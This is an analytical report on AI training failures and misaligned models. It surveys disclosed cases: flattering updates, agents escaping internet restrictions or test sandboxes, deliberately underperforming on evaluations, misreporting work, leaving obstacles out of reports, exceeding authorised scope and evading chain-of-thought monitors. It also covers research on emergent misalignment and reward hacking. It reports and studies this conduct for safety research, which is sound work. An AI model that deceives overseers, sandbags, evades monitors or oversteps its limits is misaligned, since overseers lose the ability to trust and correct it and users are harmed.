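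Expectations also affect which models are said to have fallen short. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. People made a similar complaint about GPT-4.5, but few called Grok 4 a failed run, perhaps because it hadn't been anticipated for two years.

### Delays for other reasons

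A model may be late or missing because the company lacked the GPUs to train it, not because a training run failed. By one estimate (You), a pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 because of problems with control and security. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run, which it lifted on 28 August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and paused other work on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. From outside, these events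 could look like the delays to Orion or Behemoth, but counting them as weak models would overstate how often training fails to produce a capable one.

### What spending can and can't reveal

Closed companies may not report their failed training runs, but their spending might offer indirect evidence of them. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumes two years, which brings research spending to $2 billion and total research and development spending to $5 billion.

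It then estimates the cost of the final runs, meaning those that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it puts the price of an H100 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. With the same midpoints as before, the run cost

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The other final runs were much smaller. Together they would have cost about $60 million, using the middle of Epoch's ranges and assuming their chips ran at 40% of peak speed. Final runs would then account for roughly 9% of the $5 billion. Even with all of Epoch's inputs at their high values, the share would be about a third.

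Most of the other 91% probably went to work that a successful project needs, rather than to failures. This work includes small runs to fit scaling laws, comparisons of designs, and rehearsals like the ones before GPT-4.5. An experiment that shows an idea doesn't work is still a successful experiment. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithm before paying for a large run, so heavy spending on experiments may even reduce the number of failed first attempts.

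The share of spending that goes to final training runs can also change when the failure rate doesn't. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, whose final run was probably smaller. Final runs therefore probably took a smaller part of the budget because OpenAI chose a different method. BigScience's final run produced about 37% of its project's computing emissions, a larger share than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's runs failed four times as often.

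The estimate puts a very high ceiling on the number of full-size runs OpenAI could have scrapped. Epoch's definition would count any such runs as experiments, because they didn't produce a released model. The remaining $4.55 billion could have included anywhere from zero to 11 abandoned runs as expensive as GPT-4.5's. Eleven is surely far too many, since it would leave almost nothing for other research, but the actual number can't be determined from the budget.

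Press reports don't narrow the range much. They cover companies that many journalists follow, and models whose names the public already knew or whose absence customers noticed. A run that a company abandons after three weeks, before naming or promising the model, is unlikely to become news. Successful runs go unreported too, since an employee has no reason to tell a journalist that training met its internal target.

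These six cases therefore cannot give a failure rate, because the total number of attempts is unknown and the number of models released since 2023 is not a valid substitute. Calculating a useful rate would require each developer to record every run above some size when it starts, along with its purpose and target, and to report later how it ended. An outside auditor could hold those records without publishing the designs. Without such records, the number of failed first attempts at closed companies could be close to zero or several times what the press has found.

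## Reports of capable models that misbehaved

Most of the models in the press reports disappointed people because they were too weak for their cost. A model can also be as capable as its developers hoped but behave in ways they didn't intend. Developers disclose such cases mainly in system cards, and occasionally in a post-mortem or an interview. Most of the known cases arose in post-training, where the developer decides what to reward. Several involved a revision of an existing model rather than a first attempt.

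### A reward with its sign reversed

OpenAI's sign error of 2019 is the easiest case to follow, because the whole mistake fits into one line of arithmetic. The team was fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a more positive tone. The model read 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to give each one a score, r, so that

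chance of picking continuation i = e^rᵢ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

matched their choices as closely as possible. If the four scores were 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, people should pick the first continuation about 61% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to increase a combined reward:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability of a continuation under the model being trained, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, the penalty is β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. The team needed the penalty because the reward model was trained on ordinary text, so its scores meant little for other kinds of text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* shows that models that moved further from the original earned more reward but wrote less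 naturally.

The paper describes the bug's effect without printing the faulty lines, but the arithmetic was probably as follows. Reversing the whole formula would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards text that people dislike and also text that the original model would never have written. Gibberish does very well on the second count. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, which still discouraged unnatural text, and left

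R = −r − β log(π/ρ).

The text stayed fluent because anything the original model almost never wrote stayed rare, even with the faulty formula. With the correct formula, the best possible result of training is a model that writes each continuation with a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β), where ρ is the continuation's probability under the original model. With the faulty formula, the probability is proportional to ρe^(−r/β), which still has ρ as a factor. The table gives an example with three continuations, invented numbers and β = 0.5.

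| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Probability with the correct formula | Probability with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 99% | 2 | Almost 100% | 0.4% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −3 | Almost 0% | 99.6% |
| Gibberish | One in a trillion | −1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

If the bug had reversed the whole formula and left the penalty's own sign unchanged, a model that always wrote gibberish would have earned a reward of about 14.8, compared with 5.3 for one that always wrote explicit text.

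The team evidently fixed the bug and retrained, since its published models have the intended tone. The faulty run was not a first attempt, because a change to existing code introduced the bug. The paper suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have prevented the problem by letting anyone rating the text halt training.

That remedy works when the output is obviously bad. Anyone who read a single sample would have known that something was wrong.

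### When people like the wrong answer

The same paper's summarisers were trained with a correct formula, but they mostly copied sentences. Raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for online posts and 84% of the time for news articles, so letting raters halt the training would have been little use. OpenAI conceded in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the raters' preferences "did not always match our own". When the researchers judged sets of four summaries of online posts themselves, they chose the same one as the hired raters 46% of the time. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

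On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had a vast number of users. The new version flattered people and endorsed whatever they told it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, teaching material on training from human feedback, quotes a reply that admiringly encourages someone who seems to have claimed to be God. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

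According to the lecture's summary of OpenAI's post-mortem, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The lecturer's intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. For example, if a more flattering style raises the thumbs-up reward by 0.5 and lowers the others by a combined 0.2, the total rises by 0.3 and training reinforces the style. The problem was that OpenAI misjudged how the rewards it had chosen would combine, not that there was a bug.

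The checks before release also failed to stop the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial preferred it to the old version. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their judgment, and it released the update anyway.

Reward models may have a general weakness of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares pairs of answers that differ in one superficial feature, such as wordiness, to see whether reward models and people react to it in the same way. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Further training on such pairs reduced the average disagreement by only 6.9%. This weakness can't fully explain GPT-4o's flattery, because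 users in the trial liked the flattering version too. People seem to enjoy some answers in the moment that they would not want from an adviser they relied on.

The GPT-4o update revised an existing model, so the company could easily repair the problem by switching back to the earlier version. A first attempt has no earlier version to return to, although the developer can usually keep selling its previous model.

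### Early versions of Claude models

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a mistake in the training data. Early versions of the model were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users interact with it). Anthropic then realised that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples prepared to prevent this. It added more training in the later stages of fine-tuning, and reported that flagrant cases became rare while some borderline ones remained.

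Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined one of the early versions. The model deceived people in the tests so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this version had the known problem with harmful instructions, and released a later one.

The omission was an ordinary mistake, much like SmolLM3's random-seed bug, but it produced a capable model that behaved badly rather than a weak model. Fixing it also took much less work, because Anthropic kept its pretrained model and changed the later training, whereas Hugging Face had to discard a trillion tokens of training. If Opus 4 counts as a first attempt, which depends on its scale compared with Anthropic's earlier models, its outcome was "completed after rollbacks or changes".

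Whether an early version should count as a failure is debatable. Developers use post-training to remove bad behaviour, so a version from halfway through that process will usually have some left. A model fresh from pretraining would probably do worse than any version Apollo saw, but it would not normally be called a failed run. The Opus 4 case is more than unfinished work because Anthropic believed the missing examples were already in the training data.

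Claw Times, a news site, gives a similar account of Claude Mythos Preview, based on the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026. It reports that early versions of the model left restricted test environments without authorisation and deliberately did badly on some evaluations. Anthropic gave a later version to a limited group of more than 40 partners. The account is second-hand, so its wording may be imprecise. If the claim about evaluations is right, it is the more serious of the two for estimating how often training fails, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests can hide the behaviour that the tests are meant to count.

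### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model described its own actions inaccurately more often than its predecessor did, and that it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it also sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

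In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to find a line between a model that stays within scope and one that gives up as soon as it meets "friction". OpenAI calls giving up in this way laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect.

The same training could plausibly have caused both changes, although OpenAI hasn't said so. Suppose a model works on 100 tasks and can finish 20 of them only by doing something it should first ask about. If the score counts completed tasks, a model that stops to ask gets 80 and one that presses on could get 100, so training would reward pressing on. If the score also depends on the model's own report of its work, leaving out the awkward parts could raise it further. A grader can penalise both behaviours, but only if it can tell justified persistence from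 unauthorised persistence, which often depends on what the user would have wanted.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a revision of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's safety overview described as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. So a developer can get a behaviour roughly right and then lose it in the next round of training.

According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI abandoned the release but hoped to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for future GPT-6 models. This report therefore classifies the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-6.1 Astra as "completed but not used", unless OpenAI later built on its results. The expensive pretraining remained useful. The lighter model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, did go on sale.

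The run that OpenAI stopped in September, after a model reached the internet without permission, involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, along with a lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects. The release suggests that the company had dealt with GPT-6.1's problems well enough to meet its own standard, but it doesn't show that they had gone away.

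*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's main findings. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that resemble long pieces of work, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) apparently covers this under a separate heading, "Blocker Deception". This fault closely resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which also misreported its work. The card compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, but no published figure compares them with GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem OpenAI removed.

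The company also found that the new models were easier to talk out of their rules. It adjusted their threshold for refusing risky requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company was still investigating why the models left out obstacles.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, from earlier in 2026, reported that in coding tasks the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway, but it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a similar kind of fault. Perhaps the fault was worse in GPT-6.1 Astra, or perhaps OpenAI had raised its standard after the incidents of that summer. Either way, the number of cancelled releases depends on what the company will tolerate as well as on how its models behave.

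### The missing denominator

The disclosures are easy to list, but they can't be turned into a rate.

| Model | What went wrong | When the developer noticed | What happened next | First attempt or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | Wrote what people rated worst | After training | Bug fixed, new model trained | Later run |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, 2025 | Flattered users | After release, despite testers' doubts | Withdrawn | Revision |
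| Claude Opus 4, early versions, Anthropic, 2025 | Obeyed harmful instructions, deceived testers | During post-training | Largely repaired, then released | New model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early versions, Anthropic, 2026 | Left test environments, did badly on purpose | Before release | Later version released to a limited group | New model |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI, 2026 | Exceeded users' intent more than GPT-5.5 | Before release | Released | Revision |
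| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, 2026 | More deception, more unauthorised action | Before release | Release cancelled, base model kept | Revision |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI, 2026 | Left obstacles out of reports more often | Before release | Released, cause under investigation | Revision |

These seven entries don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would also require the number of models that developers trained and tested in the same way, including the ones that behaved well, and no developer publishes that number. As with the press reports, the number of released models isn't a substitute, partly because a company tries many versions before choosing one.

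Even a complete list of models would leave two unknowns. If N is the number of models, p the share that are misaligned, d the share of those that tests detect, and s the share of detected cases that the developer discloses, then

disclosed cases = N × p × d × s.

Suppose developers trained 60 models and disclosed six cases of misalignment. If tests caught every case and developers disclosed them all, 10% of the models were misaligned. If tests caught half of the cases and developers disclosed half of those, the share was 40%. Disclosures could therefore rise because developers trained more models, a larger share were misaligned, tests caught more cases, or developers disclosed more of what they found. The table has five entries from 2025 and 2026 for models that OpenAI or Anthropic released in some form, and none from the years between 2019 and 2025. This doesn't show that models behaved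 better then, because the two companies now test for things that few people looked for in 2021 and have many more models to test.

The amount of testing has a large effect on rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent tests is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 tests would reveal it about 10% of the time, and 50,000 tests more than 99% of the time. Two developers who ran these different numbers of tests would therefore probably reach different conclusions about the same model. Even if 1,000 tests find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. Real tests are less informative than these figures imply, since they often resemble each other and miss whole kinds of situation.

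After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI searched its records of what its newer models had done during testing and warned that it might find more incidents, Rai reports. It later disclosed that agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several US government sites. ITPro notes that the known incidents came mostly from internal evaluations, not from customers' use. This may partly be because a company watches its own evaluations closely and can search its records of them.

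The number of cases also depends on the threshold for counting a model as misaligned. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how often models would carry out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3% of runs. Both models would count as misaligned with a threshold of 5%, but neither would with a threshold of 30%. Each percentage is a share of one model's test runs in one artificial situation, so these figures can't show what share of models misbehave.

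This test's result was also the opposite of OpenAI's own, which had found that GPT-6 Astra respected boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse in a particular situation, especially one that requires more skill. A weaker model may fail to complete an attack because it lacks the ability, which would make it look better behaved than it is.

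A count of withheld models can't replace a count of misaligned ones, since doing exactly what its users want can make a model too dangerous to sell. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared what people might do with it, and Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview came with warnings about the model's hacking ability.

Even with a reliable denominator, these cases would provide little evidence about first attempts. Only the two Claude models could be first attempts, and Anthropic tested several versions of each while training continued. The other five entries concern changes to systems that already worked. A simple explanation is that developers pretrain a model once and then revise it many times, so most opportunities for error come in revisions. A less simple one is that first attempts may seldom go wrong in this way.

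### Quality control or a failure that will recur

OpenAI presents its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as normal quality control. Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Jain said that the company has "an extremely high bar" for the safety and alignment of models it ships. On this view the testing worked, since OpenAI found the fault before customers did, cancelled the release, and was selling a better model about seven weeks later.

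Mowshowitz also praises the decision and OpenAI's openness about it, but he writes, "This keeps happening, and it's going to keep happening." He thinks companies are releasing models too quickly and would like them to skip versions and learn from failures like this one.

The two views are compatible. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of being bad enough to withhold. Over ten revisions, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a company could have excellent quality control and still cancel releases regularly. The number of faulty revisions that get through matters more to users. If tests catch 90% of them, the chance that at least one faulty revision reaches the public is about 10%. If tests catch half, it is about 40%. The two views therefore differ mostly on whether the tests will keep working.

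OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz concludes from the two models' similar scores on alignment tests that OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests are becoming easier for models to recognise while the tasks models take on are becoming more demanding. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show it, because they would also be similar if the two models were equally well aligned.

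OpenAI has added safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well in tests. Infobae describes Control Room, a central system that monitors the tasks the company's models carry out and can stop them. It resembles the Andon cord OpenAI's researchers wanted in 2019, with software in place of the human raters. Control Room could limit the harm from a faulty model, but it wouldn't make one less likely.

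OpenAI also wants to write a structured safety argument before it trains a frontier model. Its draft guidelines, which Mowshowitz summarises, cover tests of alignment, the ability to return to an earlier version, investigation of causes and public disclosure afterwards. He would go further and count any attempt by a model to do something it shouldn't as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. That rule would raise the reported numbers without any change in the models, but the numbers would measure behaviour better because they would no longer depend on how good the safeguards were. If OpenAI applied the process to every large training run and published the uneventful results too, it would provide the total number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate for at least one company.

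## Experiments that produce capable but misaligned models

Developers' disclosures rarely show what caused a model's misalignment, but controlled experiments can isolate a cause, as they can for instability. Such experiments by several groups have shown that fairly ordinary training choices can give a capable model unintended aims, though they have not shown how often this happens.

### How ordinary training can teach the wrong thing

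Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples and reinforcement learning rewards it for certain behavior, but neither specifies why the model should behave that way. If a coding exercise rewards any program that passes the tests, the model earns the same score whether it solves the problem or tampers with the tests.

A model can learn to cheat from its training data, without a bug like OpenAI's 2019 sign error. Many developers fine-tune on answers written by another model, and some of those answers may cheat. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that when as few as 1% of these examples contained reward hacking, models learned the behavior and it resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also strengthened the behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

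### Misalignment from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour across many subjects.

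Betley's team also trained two comparison groups of models. For the first, they paired the same requests with secure code. For the second, they kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second comparison is more informative because it changed only the apparent reason for the insecure code.

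Some of the original researchers have since repeated the comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 seven times on the classroom data and seven times on the secure code. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another model judge them. Both groups had misalignment rates near zero. But when the researchers phrased the questions as requests for class materials, the models trained on the classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure-code models stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%.

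Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the main result on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it wasn't specific to code. They trained models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

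Wang and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

Naturally occurring mistakes were much less harmful. Wang's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code and poor answers to mathematics questions. After the team excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. This suggests that a dataset with some honest errors is less risky than one with 6,000 deliberately bad answers.

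### Misalignment from reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train on thousands of insecure programs, but many use reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating on such tasks could also lead to broader misalignment. They used tasks and scoring programs from the company's real training.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe Anthropic's procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic first gave its model descriptions of some ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone had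 no such effect, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused the misbehavior.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha's team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The team trained them on programming-contest problems that it had made vulnerable to three kinds of cheating. For comparison, it trained some models on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

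When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. The team also ran each model twice with the synthetic documents instead of the description in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. The table gives the share of misaligned responses in the four Olmo runs.

| Run | Average over six tests | Frame Colleague test | Monitor Disruption test |
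|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first 7B run, a single test, Frame Colleague, accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points in the total across the six tests. The other five tests average 2.4%, lower than the second run's 4.2%. The 7B comparison model also became slightly more misaligned without any loopholes, so it is less clear that cheating caused the result. The evidence is better for the 32B model, whose average rose significantly above its comparison model's.

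The most extreme examples came from a configuration error that gave some models both the synthetic documents and the prompt describing the loopholes. Several became more misaligned, but the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less so.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later replication, had more consistent results. It used four or five reinforcement-learning runs in each setting and found that reward hacking increased misalignment on average. The increase shrank or disappeared when the researchers closed the loopholes or used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Anthropic had also found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the effect.

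But learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming problems. It scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment, but it had become more likely to pretend it had used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning alone didn't even get the group's Qwen 3 models to cheat.

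### How a narrow habit might spread

The leading explanation is that the model learns a character as well as a coding habit. During pretraining it is trained on text by and about many kinds of people, so it can imitate a careful expert, a sarcastic friend or a villain. Fine-tuning on insecure code then makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would write such code, because doing so lowers the loss. If those characters would also lie or recommend crime, the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

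A simplified calculation shows why the reason for the code might matter. Suppose that the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 of acting as a malicious character rather than a helpful one. Suppose also that the malicious character would supply flawed code without being asked 50% of the time, and the helpful one 5% of the time. Each example then favours the malicious character by a factor of ten, so after n examples

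odds of malicious to helpful = (1/1,000) × 10ⁿ.

After three examples the odds are even. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both characters might comply 50% of the time, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. Real training doesn't update the model this neatly, and it uses thousands of examples, but the calculation matches the difference between Betley's groups.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They then strengthened each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The feature that most affected misalignment is active on toxic speech from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave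 better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also called themselves a different character, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

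### Rival explanations

The effect might instead be ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves most like its training data on questions that resemble that data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

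The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship for a single question, because the researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Their experiment on data format is more convincing. They rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If a change of character were the whole explanation, the format should matter much less.

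*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the original model's internal activity helped predict which questions would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model could learn a malicious character and use it mainly in situations that resemble its training.

Some of these results may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice, then switched to safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and even protect the model when training on risky advice resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and they could misalign the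 model again. This is stronger evidence against quick, lasting repair than against emergent misalignment itself.

### Repairing the models

Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from their insecure-code model to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training it instead on a similar number of correct health answers reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though those answers were unrelated to code.

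However, repair can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They tested three models trained this way on eight standard questions, with 100 answers per question from each model. When told to write their answers inside a code template, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, or about ten out of 2,400, compared with one without the template.

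Mixing good and bad data from the start hid the problem far better. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the code template, the rate was 25%, so a developer who tested only the standard questions would have thought the model was fine.

In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce alignment failures by themselves (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to work on, one at a time, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model on one GPU, and used the score to choose its next idea. Five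 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, a model that improved from 0.60 to 0.94 would have closed 85% of the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve the model's result on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

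The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is somewhat too high. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent sessions they monitored, and excluded it.

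The target models were ordinary released models with up to 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show that the same methods would repair an emergently misaligned model. In a smaller experiment that more closely resembled repairing a first attempt, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The early version's scores on the ten faults then approached those of the released model.

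### Whether repair changes the score of a first attempt

If a developer finds and fixes a fault before it considers the model finished, the first attempt should count as "completed after rollbacks or changes". If the developer finds the fault later, the attempt should still count as capable but misaligned, even if the repair takes only an afternoon. Otherwise, a better repair method would appear to reduce the number of misaligned first attempts when it had only made them easier to fix.

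A failure is still much less serious if it is easy to repair, because the pretraining can be saved. This is why OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and keep its base model. But anyone counting failures should record the model's behaviour before and after repair separately, and test both versions with prompts that resemble the training data. Such tests are easy to write for someone who knows what went wrong, but blind auditors have to find the fault without that knowledge.

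### Why these rates are not base rates

Li and colleagues note that Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so it can arise without anyone looking for it. In most later experiments, researchers set out to produce it by choosing bad data, leaving loopholes in the scoring or telling the model how to cheat. Golechha's team mostly tested each model just after its cheating peaked, which is a sensible way to study the effect but gives a poor estimate of how common it is.

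Researchers often chose questions that were likely to draw harmful answers. Li and colleagues started with 2,000 user prompts and kept the 822 that a model instructed to be evil had answered harmfully. The rate of harmful answers to such questions will be higher than in ordinary use.

The experiments also skip part of the path to a real failure. For misalignment caused by reward hacking, the chance is roughly

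chance of a usable loophole × chance that the model learns to use it × chance that the habit spreads.

If the three chances were 30%, 50% and 20%, for example, 3% of training runs would end up misaligned in this way. Adding a loophole on purpose raises the first chance to 100%, and describing it to the model raises the second. Even a perfect estimate of the third chance, 20%, would be nearly seven times the real rate of 3%.

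Like the attack rates for GPT-6 Astra, most of the published percentages are also shares of one model's answers, not of training runs.

### What a base-rate study would need

To measure the base rate of misalignment, researchers would run an ordinary training recipe many times with different random seeds, keeping whatever loopholes and bad data it happens to contain. They would decide in advance which tests to use and what threshold counts as misaligned, and they would report every run.

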